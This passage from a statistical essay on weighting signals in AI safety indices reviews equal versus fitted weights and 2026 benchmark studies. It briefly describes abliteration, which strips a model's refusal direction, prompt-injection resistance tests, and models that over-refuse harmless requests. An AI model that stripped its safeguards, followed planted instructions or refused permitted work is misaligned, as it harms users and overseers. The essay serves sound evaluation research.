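Wainer's second condition is also weak, since signals with correlations of 0.02 satisfy it and the table above shows that such small correlations help little. Strong correlations can make the first condition harder to meet, because when signals overlap heavily, the best formula may give one of them a negative weight to correct for another. Rozeboom accepted a more limited version of Wainer's thesis, that small adjustments to the weights make almost no difference if the signals are fairly numerous and at least modestly correlated and the weights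 are already roughly right. He wrote that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort." Wainer moderated his position in a later paper, as Laughlin (1979) acknowledges in a footnote to *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*.

Rozeboom's version applies to AgentCanary's weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, where the 0.6 is unexplained. If the three marks had equal spreads and correlations of 0.3 with each other, the weighted score would correlate at 0.99 with one using weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and at 0.98 with one using 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

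### How well an equal-weight sum predicts

Two scores can agree closely and both predict badly, so agreement between weights is only half of the matter. The validity of an equal-weight sum also follows from a simple formula. The sum's covariance with a standardised criterion is the total of the signals' separate validities, and dividing by the sum's standard deviation gives

√k × average validity / √(1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between signals)

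Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) use this formula in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*. The formula holds exactly even when the correlations differ from pair to pair.

If three signals each have a validity of 0.5 and correlate at 0.3 with one another, their sum has a validity of 0.68. Adding a fourth signal with a validity of 0.1 and the same correlation with the others lowers the average validity to 0.4 and the validity of the sum to 0.58. The fourth signal contains a little information about the outcome, but equal weighting gives it as much influence as the better signals, and most of what it adds to the sum is unrelated to the outcome. It would need a validity of about 0.39 to avoid lowering the sum's validity, or 0.15 if it were uncorrelated with the other three.

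This is a reason not to keep adding tests to an equally weighted index just because each has some connection to safety. An extra signal could never make a regression with the correct weights less accurate, because its weight could be set to zero.

An equal-weight sum can even do worse than its best component. If three components have validities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, their sum has a validity of 0.41. Hogarth and Karelaia found the same effect in simulated data sets of 20 cases each. They used half of the cases to estimate what each method needed, then checked how often the method picked the better of two cases from the other half. In data sets with three components and average correlations of 0.4 to 0.5, the most valid component was right 64% to 80% of the time, and the equal-weight sum was right 62% to 67% of the time.

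The formula also implies that higher correlations between signals make the choice of weights less important but reduce the validity of the sum, because the signals repeat one another. If three signals each have a validity of 0.5, their sum has a validity of 0.87 when they are unrelated, 0.68 when their correlations are 0.3 and 0.54 when their correlations are 0.8. Hogarth had used the same formula in 1978 to ask how many experts to consult. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, he found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than simply adding the most accurate ones. Likewise, a safety index made of six near-copies of one jailbreak test would give a very stable ranking, but an evaluator would learn almost nothing new from the last five tests.

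### The flat maximum

Imperfect weights can also predict well if their weighted sum correlates highly with the best score, which is the weighted sum with the highest possible validity. The part of the criterion that the best score fails to predict is uncorrelated with every signal, so any other weighted sum's validity is the best score's validity multiplied by the correlation between the two. If equal weights give a score that correlates 0.97 with the best score, they keep 97% of its validity.

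As weights move away from the best ones, this correlation falls slowly at first. In an example where six signals correlate at 0.3 with each other and the best weights are equal, a score loses about 1% of its validity when its weights have a c of 0.25, 3% at 0.5, and 12% at 1. Doubling the error in the weights roughly quadruples the loss. A graph of validity against weights therefore has a broad, nearly level top, which researchers call the flat maximum.

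Waller points out in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that, with three or more predictors, any set of weights other than the best is one of infinitely many that fit equally well. Suppose three unrelated signals deserve equal weights. Weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 keep 93% of the best validity, and so do weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, even though the first set gives the first signal three times the weight of the last and the second set does the reverse. The two scores predict equally well, but their correlation is only 0.71, so they would order about a quarter of all pairs of agents differently. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights reflect which signals matter most.

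Some researchers have seen this insensitivity as a problem, because they can't tell from the data which model of a decision is right. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it is useful in practice, because people can choose whichever scoring system is cheapest to build and easiest to use. Both views are reasonable, for different purposes. Someone who only needs predictions can use the simplest weights, but a regulator who has to explain why deception counts twice as much as leaked passwords can't justify that by how well the weights predict.

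The rule about keeping 97% of the validity applies only to comparisons with the best score. Two scores that both fall short of the best could correlate at 0.97 while one has a validity of 0.50 and the other 0.26. That would be an extreme case, in which the small difference between the two scores was closely related to the criterion.

### What no weights can change

If one agent dominates another, meaning it does at least as well on every signal and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights, however the signals are correlated. The difference between the two agents' composite scores is the weighted sum of their differences on each signal. None of these differences is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. Every signal must be oriented so that higher values are better, but the signals don't need a common scale, because standardising a signal doesn't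 change which agent does better on it.

Among the invented agents, B beats C on all three signals, so no positive weights can put C first. There is a trade-off between A and C, because C ignores more planted instructions than A. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would move C above A.

Positive correlations between signals make dominance more common. If six signals are normally distributed and uncorrelated, one agent dominates the other in 1 of 32 pairs. If the correlations are all 0.5, this happens in 2 of 7 pairs. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of signals grows, and a chance result on one noisy test can hide it.

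Hogarth and Karelaia tested a rule that picked the dominant case when there was one and otherwise chose at random. It was right 53% to 63% of the time on the held-out cases, compared with 60% to 82% for equal weights. In the data sets with five signals, the rule did better when the average correlation was 0.6 than when it was 0.1. Dominance is a safe way to order the pairs it covers, but it does not settle most decisions.

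*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that weights are irrelevant when people choose from the top of a list, because changing them hardly changes the ranking. McClelland had argued nearly the opposite. A buyer who wants one option can discard every dominated one, and among the options that remain, an advantage on one attribute must come with a disadvantage on another. If there are only two attributes, their rank correlation among the remaining options is exactly −1, even if they were positively correlated in the full list. McClelland's argument is stronger when the leading options involve real trade-offs, because two sets of weights can produce highly correlated rankings of the whole list and still put different options first.

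He cites a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, which the Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted. Under the club's weights, its top car scored 68 points, and the car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59, or 13% less.

The Denver bullets show the same problem on a smaller scale. McClelland compared 80 bullets on only stopping power and avoiding serious injury, and found that just three could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. With both attributes scaled from 0 to 1, one bullet scored 1 for stopping power and 0 for avoiding injury, another scored 0 and 1, and the third scored 0.28 and 0.86. Equal weights choose the third. If the right weight for stopping power were 0.7, the third bullet would score 0.45 and the most powerful one 0.70.

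When people can't agree on weights, they can still limit how badly the choice might turn out. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* proposes scoring each undominated option by the share of the highest available value it achieves under its least favourable weights, then choosing the option with the highest score. This score equals the lowest ratio found by comparing the option with the best available result on each criterion. The third bullet scores 0.28 and the other two score 0, so the method picks the same bullet as equal weights. But the 0.28 depends on where each scale puts its zero, so people who disagree about weights would still have to agree on what counts as the worst possible result.

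## What can weights be fitted to, and how many agents does it take before fitting helps?

To find the best weights, a regression needs a criterion value for every agent. The natural criterion is the harm each agent goes on to do, but serious incidents are rare, and rare events are hard to predict even from perfect information. Suppose the agents in an index average one serious incident a year, and their true yearly rates have a standard deviation of 0.5. If incidents happen at random moments, chance gives the yearly counts a variance of 1, and the real differences between agents add only 0.25. The true rates would therefore explain only 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance in the counts. If the agents averaged ten incidents a year and the standard deviation rose in proportion to 5, the true rates would explain 71%.

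Anyone who wants learned weights before agents have done much harm has to fit them to something else.

### Substitutes for observed harm

Weights can be fitted to expert grades instead of outcomes, as in the models of judges that Dawes studied. A panel's grades depend largely on the same behaviour as the signals, so the signals can explain much of the variation in the grades. But collecting more grades only makes the weights match the panel's grading more closely. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, the doctors' severity ratings were almost unrelated to survival, so fitting weights to more ratings would not have improved predictions of survival.

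Researchers can also build a contrast themselves by comparing ordinary models with copies that have lost their safety training. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for buyers who have no labelled safety tests, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to advise people in Norwegian. In its tool, SimpleAudit, one language model, the auditor, plays the user for several turns, and another, the judge, grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100.

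For the contrast, they took three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and an "abliterated" copy of each. Abliteration removes the direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and leaves its other abilities much the same. All six models went through eight Norwegian scenarios ten times, with various auditors and judges. The score had to meet three requirements:

- It had to separate the ordinary models from the abliterated ones. With the more capable local auditors and judges, a run of an ordinary model scored higher than a run of its abliterated copy in 89% to 100% of pairings.
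- It had to depend more on the model under test than on the auditor or judge. The model under test explained 52% of the variance left after allowing for the other two. The auditor explained 28% and the judge 25% on the same measure.
- It had to be stable. For ordinary models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and the score from nine runs was 0.9 points away. Part of that fall is automatic, because the shorter averages reuse runs from the ten.

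The cheap judges in the experiment also varied in the quality of their verdicts. The smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" grade to 44% of the conversations that OpenAI's GPT-5 had graded as critical or high severity. The two largest local judges did so for about 10% of them, and GPT-5 did so for 4% on a second reading.

Gautam and colleagues ran a similar test on the 38 scoring dimensions that come with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. They counted a dimension as responsive if its scores differed by at least half a point on a ten-point scale, and by more than chance would explain, either between an ordinary model and its abliterated copy or between a small model and a larger one.

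| Result | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never appeared in any conversation | 13 |
| Appeared in under 5% of conversations | 8 |
| Appeared, but responded to neither comparison | 3 |
| Responded only to model size | 4 |
| Responded only to removal of refusals | 4 |
| Responded to both | 6 |

Only ten of the 38 dimensions responded to the safety contrast between ordinary and abliterated models. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" varied mainly with the model under test, as they should, but they reflected the model's size. At two of the three sizes, they separated ordinary from abliterated models about as well as guessing or worse. Scores for "admirable" conduct responded to the contrast, but they depended at least as much on the judge as on the model under test. Scores for refusing harmless requests hardly changed when the models' refusals were removed, perhaps because the eight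 scenarios gave the models few opportunities to refuse such requests.

A general mark for "concerning" behaviour passed every requirement. Two other marks, "disappointing" and "needs attention", had effects of a similar size, more than 3.5 points, although Petri's designers had included them as distractors. A regression fitted to this contrast would give weight to both. It would give no weight to the 13 dimensions that never appeared, even if they matter in another setting. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast tests safety that comes from training a model to refuse and doesn't cover all unsafe behaviour. An agent that is polite but deletes the wrong database could look safe under weights fitted this way.

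Weights can also come from the signals alone, with no criterion. The usual method is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum with the largest spread for weights of a given overall size. It gives the most weight to signals that vary together. Suppose an index has five jailbreak tests that correlate at 0.8 with each other and one deception test that correlates with none of them. The first principal component gives the jailbreak tests equal weights and the deception test zero weight. This happens because deception has only one test, and adding four more versions of that test would change the result.

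Gautam and colleagues found that one component accounted for 53% of the variance in Petri's 14 responsive dimensions, and that four were needed to reach 80%. Some of those dimensions vary with model size, so a large component may partly measure capability.

### Transcripts are plentiful, but agents are few

In a later experiment, Gautam and colleagues compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, at four sizes each. They ran each model ten times on each of 36 scenarios, which produced 2,880 conversations from only eight models.

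A score that ranks agents needs weights that hold across agents, so the sample size is the number of agents. Each agent contributes one value for each signal and one for the criterion. More conversations per agent make those values more precise, but they add no information about how another agent's signals relate to its incidents. With eight agents, a regression with six weights and a constant would fit almost perfectly whatever the outcomes were. Conversations would be the right sample for a different task, such as predicting which of one agent's conversations will go wrong.

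The same distinction applies to the 89% to 100% of pairings in the Norwegian experiment. Each percentage comes from comparing ten runs of one model with ten runs of another. The uncertainty ranges show how much the result might change if someone ran the same two models again. They don't cover another company's model, which could behave quite differently. Four sizes of model from one family also add less information than four unrelated models, because they may share the same quirks.

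Extra conversations still help by making signals more reliable, meaning that less of their variation is measurement noise. De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, simulated the effect of reliability for a single predictor. With samples of 25 to 200 and a true correlation with the outcome of only 0.20 or 0.25, lowering the predictor's reliability from 1 to 0.5 barely increased the prediction error. The lower reliability still matters for ranking agents, because it reduces a correlation of 0.20 to 0.14, which halves the variance explained. The total error hardly changes because 96% of the variance was unexplained to begin with.

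Even a large sample of agents may not represent the agents that the weights will be used to rank. In 1951 the psychologist Charles Mosier distinguished between testing on new cases from the same population and testing on a different population. If an evaluator fits weights to this year's agents and uses them to rank next year's, holding out some of this year's agents provides only the first kind of test.

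### The break-even number of agents

Four quantities roughly determine when fitted weights start to predict better than equal ones: the number of signals k, the number of agents n, the share R² of the criterion's variance that the best possible score explains, and the correlation r between the equal-weight score and that best score.

Regression picks up noise with every weight it estimates. If the signals are standardised and unrelated, the random error in each weight has a variance of about (1 − R²)/n, where 1 − R² is the part of the criterion that no weighted sum can predict. With k weights, the prediction error grows by about

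k(1 − R²)/n

The same total applies to correlated signals, because they can be recombined into k unrelated ones without changing the predictions.

Equal weights have a different cost. Their validity is r times that of the best score, so they explain r²R² of the variance and miss R²(1 − r²), however many agents there are. To predict an actual number of incidents, they also need one fitted quantity, a scale factor that converts the score into incidents. That adds an error of about (1 − R²)/n. Fitting all the weights is therefore better when

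k(1 − R²)/n < R²(1 − r²) + (1 − R²)/n

which rearranges to

n > (k − 1)(1 − R²) / (R²(1 − r²))

The table applies this to the earlier example of six signals, three of which deserve three times the weight of the others.

| Correlation between signals | r | Break-even, R² = 0.1 | Break-even, R² = 0.3 | Break-even, R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.983 | 1,305 | 338 | 145 |
| 0.3 | 0.967 | 688 | 178 | 76 |
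| 0 | 0.894 | 225 | 58 | 25 |
| −0.1 | 0.803 | 127 | 33 | 14 |

When R² is 0.3, the break-even is about 178 agents if the signals correlate at 0.3 and about 33 if they correlate at −0.1. The break-even is very sensitive to r when r is high. Rounding r from 0.967 to 0.97 raises it from 178 to 197, and nobody could know r that precisely before fitting the weights.

When harm is rare, it takes many more agents before fitting helps. With the same r of 0.967, the break-even would be at least 306 agents if they averaged one incident a year, because even perfect signals could explain only 20% of the variance. If they averaged ten incidents, it would be at least 31.

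The formula is approximate because it assumes that new agents have the same signal values as the agents used for fitting. If the signals and the criterion are normally distributed and the new agents are a fresh sample, the break-even is higher by k + 2. For six signals, this raises it from 178 agents to 186, and from 33 to 41. With six signals and an R² of 0.3, a regression fitted to fewer than 22 agents would on average have a larger squared error than predicting the mean criterion value for every agent.

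Dawes's psychiatric data provide a rough check on the formula. With 11 questionnaire scores, equal weights had a validity of 0.34 and regression weights 0.46, so r was about 0.74 and R² about 0.21. For these values, the formula gives a break-even below 100 patients, even with the correction. Dawes had 861 patients, and regression weights clearly predicted better than equal weights.

The analysis so far uses squared error. Correlation is the better measure for a company that only needs to rank agents, as Dawes argued, but the number of agents needed before fitting helps is almost the same when r is close to 1. Errors in the fitted weights lower the squared correlation between the fitted score and the best score by about (k − 1)(1 − R²)/(nR²). Fitting ranks agents better than equal weights when this loss is smaller than the loss from equal weights, 1 − r².

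*A Constrained Linear Estimator for Multiple Regression* (Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu, 2010) also treats fixed weights as a regression in which the data determine only a scale factor. It measures error in the weights, relative to the best weights, instead of error in the predictions. When every pair of signals has the same correlation, as in the table, both measures give the same break-even point.

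They also proved a result that partly defends weights based on shared variation. If nothing is known about how the signals relate to the criterion, the first principal component gives the fixed weights with the smallest worst-case error. Its scores are the most spread out, which makes the scale factor easiest to estimate. If all the signals have the same positive correlation with each other, these weights are equal. In the example with five jailbreak tests, though, the first component would still leave out deception, because "worst case" refers to errors in the weights, not the severity of the harm.

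*A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares* (Davis-Stober, 2011) extended the analysis to any fixed weights. Whether they have a lower error than regression depends on the sample size, the error variance and how predictable the criterion is. The paper also gives tight bounds on the share of all possible true weights for which the fixed weights have the lower error. Under the break-even formula, equal weights beat regression with six signals and an R² of 0.3 when r is above about 0.94 for 100 agents, or 0.88 for 50.

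### Rules of thumb from simulations

The psychologists Dana and Dawes also used simulation to look for the point at which regression starts to outperform simpler weights, in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (2004). They drew samples from large real and artificial data sets, estimated weights from each sample, and applied them to the whole data set. They compared regression with equal weights and with correlation weights, which are each predictor's own correlation with the outcome. A blog post, *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), quotes their advice to avoid regression unless the error is extremely small by the standards of social science or there are more than 100 observations per predictor.

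For six signals, that would mean more than 600 agents. When R² is 0.3, the formula gives a number that high only if r is about 0.99. When R² is 0.1, an r of 0.96 is enough. So the rule suits outcomes that are hard to predict and signals that should have nearly equal weights, but it is too strict for many other cases.

Nelson (2018) partly replicated the study in a Vanderbilt University doctoral dissertation, *Simpler Isn't Better*, and disputed the advice. In simulations limited to conditions Nelson considered plausible in social science, equal and correlation weights could perform quite differently from how Dana and Dawes had described. Nelson recommended keeping regression unless the researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the quantities in the model are related.

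The break-even formula may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Which method does better depends on r and R², so the choice of simulated conditions largely determines the result. Nelson's advice is reasonable for a survey of several hundred people, where regression has enough data to do well under many conditions, but it would be poor advice for someone with eight agents.

Other simulations have found different sample sizes at which regression matches or beats equal weights. *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (Ayres, 2020) cites Schmidt's 1971 finding that regression needed at least 200 cases to do better than equal weights, and Dorans and Drasgow's 1978 finding that it needed about 120 to do as well. Claudy found in 1972 that equal weights did best in 16 of 18 artificial populations when the sample had 20 cases. In populations where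 the predictors had similar validities and correlations between 0 and 0.40, equal weights did best at every sample size Claudy tried.

In Ayres's simulations, regression gained on equal weights as the sample grew, as the predictors' validities became more uneven, and as the predictors became more strongly correlated with one another. The last result seems to contradict the finding that correlated signals make weights matter less. That finding holds when the best weights stay the same as correlations rise, but Ayres held the validities fixed, and then higher correlations make the best weights more uneven. Suppose two signals have validities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the signals are uncorrelated, the equal-weight score has a correlation of 0.97 with the best score. If they correlate at 0.6, this falls to 0.89, and the best weight for the weaker signal is zero. At 0.8 it falls to 0.80, and that weight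 is negative.

Simple weights also do better on real data sets when there are few cases. In *Simple Regression Models* (2017), Lichtenberg and Şimşek compared simple methods, including equal weights, with state-of-the-art regression on 60 data sets. The simple methods routinely did better, especially with small samples. No single simple method predicted well on every data set, but on nearly every data set at least one did. An evaluator would still have to work out which one to use.

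The *Notes* criticise Dana and Dawes for not explaining their result as a trade-off between the systematic error of equal weights and the sample-to-sample variation of fitted weights, which are right on average. For very small samples, the *Notes* recommend using all the data to test a score and none of it to fit one. An evaluator with known incident counts for eight agents, for example, could use all eight to check a hand-set score. The estimate of its validity would be rough, but it would come from data that hadn't been used to set the weights.

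### Shrinking towards equal weights

Shrinkage towards equal weights is a compromise between the two methods. If an evaluator moves a fraction s of the way from equal weights to the fitted ones, the random error in the fitted weights counts for only s² as much, and the error from wrongly assuming equality falls to (1 − s)² of its full size. The total is smallest when

s = n / (n + N)

where N is the break-even number. With 60 agents and a break-even of 178, the best choice is to move a quarter of the way. At the break-even itself, it is to move halfway.

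The table shows each method's loss, in percentage points of the criterion's variance, with 60 agents, six signals and an R² of 0.3. It leaves out the loss due to the scale factor, which is the same for all three methods.

| r | Equal weights | Regression | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.967 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.803 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The mixture beats equal weights by only half a point when equal weights are nearly right, but by almost seven points when they are badly wrong. An evaluator who doesn't know which is the case therefore has a good reason to use the mixture.

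Finding the right mixture still requires an estimate of r and R². De Rooij and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the psychologist Richard Darlington's 1978 work on shrinking a single predictor's weight towards zero. Darlington showed that some amount of shrinkage always beats plain regression on average. If the true correlation is 0.3, the fitted weight should be multiplied by 0.69 with 25 cases and by 0.95 with 200. But researchers don't know the true correlation, so in practice they try several amounts of shrinkage and keep the one that best predicts held-out cases. For a safety score, that means holding out whole agents, and with only a few agents the choice of shrinkage will be unreliable.

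Laughlin reached a similar method in 1979 by starting from a prior belief that the weights are equal and updating it with data. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) give a modern version in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*. They choose the weights that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty, which is a chosen constant times the sum of the squared differences between every pair of weights. A constant of zero gives ordinary regression, and a very large one gives equal weights.

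On artificial data with 20 predictors, the method did best overall when all the true weights were positive. With small samples it beat both equal weights and methods that shrink the weights towards zero, and with large samples it matched those shrinkage methods. Its lead over the next-best method narrowed when the true weights were more widely spread. But the data had unrealistically little noise. In the main example, where the true weights lay between 2 and 8, the predictors explained more than 99% of the variance. Incident counts would be far noisier, so shrinkage should help at larger sample sizes than it did in these tests.

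De Rooij and colleagues compared shrinkage towards equality with shrinkage towards zero on real data. They predicted symptoms of depression from nine scales that measure how people cope with bad experiences, such as blaming themselves or expecting catastrophe. To shrink towards equality with standard software, they replaced the nine scores with their sum and each score's difference from the person's average, then penalised only the weights on the differences. The average squared error on held-out cases was 88.45, 4% lower than the 92.16 for shrinkage towards zero. The gain is small and comes from one data set, but shrinkage towards equality predicted better even though the researchers hadn't oriented the scales and one of them, positive reappraisal, needed a negative weight.

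The direction of each signal still matters a great deal. In Lichtenberg and Şimşek's simulations, shrinking weights towards equality did less well relative to shrinking them towards zero as more of the true weights became negative. If half the signals in a safety index point the wrong way, equal weights make the signals cancel, so shrinking the fitted weights towards equality moves the index towards measuring almost nothing.

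## What happens when safety signals are unrelated or pull against each other?

Even when every signal has the right sign, an agent that does well on one may do badly on another. Different weights give nearly the same ranking only if the signals tend to rise and fall together. Several studies from 2026 measured this by giving many safety tests to the same AI models. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones conflict strongly, while most other pairs of safety tests are weakly related. Tests of a single behaviour sometimes agree closely.

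### Eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 language models to 5,255 test items from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three are OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous; TruthfulQA, which checks whether it tells the truth; and Health-ORSC, which covers health questions.

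They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved traits that could explain the correlations between scores. If safety were a single trait, one factor would account for most of the differences between models. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three factors were:

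- **Refusal strictness.** Three tests of refusing harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) were at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard was at the other.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combined TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, although Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal.
- **Contextual harm.** This combined Health-ORSC with AdvBench, another refusal test.

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but almost none with truthfulness (0.01). The usual statistical criteria disagreed about whether there were two factors or three, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a firm result.

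HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard scores were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

Because of this conflict, OR-Bench-Hard has a correlation of −0.32 with a plain sum of the three scores, even though it is one of them. By the formula for composite scores, its covariance with the sum is 1 − 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.44. Answering harmless requests raises a model's sum, yet the models with the highest sums tend to answer fewer of them. Doubling OR-Bench-Hard's weight, so that it counts as much as the two refusal tests together, raises its correlation with the total to +0.39. The correlation between the old and new totals is only 0.75, so they would order about 23% of all pairs of models differently. If the three signals had correlations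 of 0.3 with each other, the old and new totals would have a correlation of 0.97.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, which raised the average correlation among the three scores from −0.18 to 0.78. Twenty-five items chosen to suit each model then reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the resulting total measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would come first. Evaluators who want models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones have to accept a score whose components conflict.

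Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.10. For eight signals with this average, a score that weights half of them at 1.5 and the other half at 0.5 should still have a correlation of about 0.94 with the equally weighted score, provided that the weights are unrelated to which signals conflict. Moving weight from refusal to answering harmless requests would change the ranking much more. Equal weights already favour refusal, because five of the eight benchmarks test it and only OR-Bench-Hard is mainly about answering harmless requests.

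### Learned weights for individual test items

The same study shows how unstable learned weights can be. The Rasch model treats every test item as equally informative, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a model with one more quantity per item. It gives the chance of a correct response as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. An AI model's estimated ability depends on its responses only through a weighted count, in which each correct response counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. The discriminations are therefore learned weights.

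To test whether the weights were stable, the researchers randomly split the AI models into two halves and fitted the weights separately in each. They then measured how much of their discrimination the 25 most discriminating items in the first half kept in the second. With ordinary fitting, these items kept 28% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values, they kept 68% and 76%. Some loss is inevitable because the highest of several hundred noisy estimates are usually too high.

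It isn't clear that the unequal weights were worth estimating. They did better than equal weights on all eight benchmarks under one standard criterion for comparing models, but equal weights did better on seven under another, which penalises additional parameters more heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept the unequal weights because the estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. The case for unequal weights would be much weaker for an evaluator with 20 models instead of 192.

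### A wider range of tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Tests of the same capability tended to rank models similarly, but tests of the same safety concept agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero.

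They also found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Developers may be getting better at training models to tell the two kinds of request apart, but each figure comes from fewer than 30 models.

Positive correlations can be misleading too. In tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that grading by a language model predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared concept did. A composite of several such tests might have a stable ranking partly because of how the tests were graded.

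BBQ tests for social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A typical item says that a man and a woman both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

A composite can be valid even when its signals are weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that needn't be related. If each safety signal covers a different danger, there is no reason to expect them to agree. But the weights affect the ranking more when the signals are weakly correlated.

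### Where one factor is enough

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied only refusal in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages that covers 18 kinds of harm, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and ran each prompt ten times. The first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second, well above their required ratio of 3. Models that refused one kind of harmful request more often than other models did also tended to refuse the other kinds more often. An evaluator combining the 18 categories could therefore use almost any reasonable weights.

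The 61 configurations are weaker evidence than 61 separate models would be, because they came from only 16 models, most run at several output-randomness settings. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on another set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about HarmBench. They took the responses of 81 models to 398 items, hid a fifth of the responses, and tried to predict them. They measured error by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The log-loss was 0.470 with one factor and 0.287 with two. A more flexible one-factor model, which gave each item a minimum chance of a safe response, reached 0.322. The lowest log-loss, 0.258, came from a model with three factors, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer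 context and requests for copyrighted text.

Copyright may explain part of the difference between the two studies. It accounts for a quarter of HarmBench's items, and none of MultiJail's 18 categories covers it. A model can consistently refuse requests about weapons but still reproduce song lyrics, so even an index that uses only HarmBench involves a choice about how much weight to give copyright.

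### Tests of agents

All of these studies mostly tested models answering prompts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark could stand in for another. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. Only five models completed one of them, AgentDojo, which left three with wide coverage:

- R-Judge has a model read records of what agents did and decide whether each record is safe. Wang and colleagues mainly used specificity, the share of harmless records that the model judges to be harmless.
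- InjecAgent measures how often an agent resists instructions planted in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps. The safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task that it completes.

The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks, in an analysis that also included two knowledge tests.

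R-Judge and AgentHarm at first seemed to trade off strongly, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation fell to near zero when the sample grew to 18. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An evaluator with seven agents therefore can't tell from the data whether two signals conflict. Even 18 is a small sample, and the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

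Some of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks calculate their scores. R-Judge's main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. Specificity has the opposite weakness, because a model that always answered "safe" would score perfectly.

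AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The top score, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge and resisted only 32% of planted instructions. It may have scored well because it was too weak to complete the harmful tasks, and no choice of weights can separate inability from restraint if the signal mixes them.

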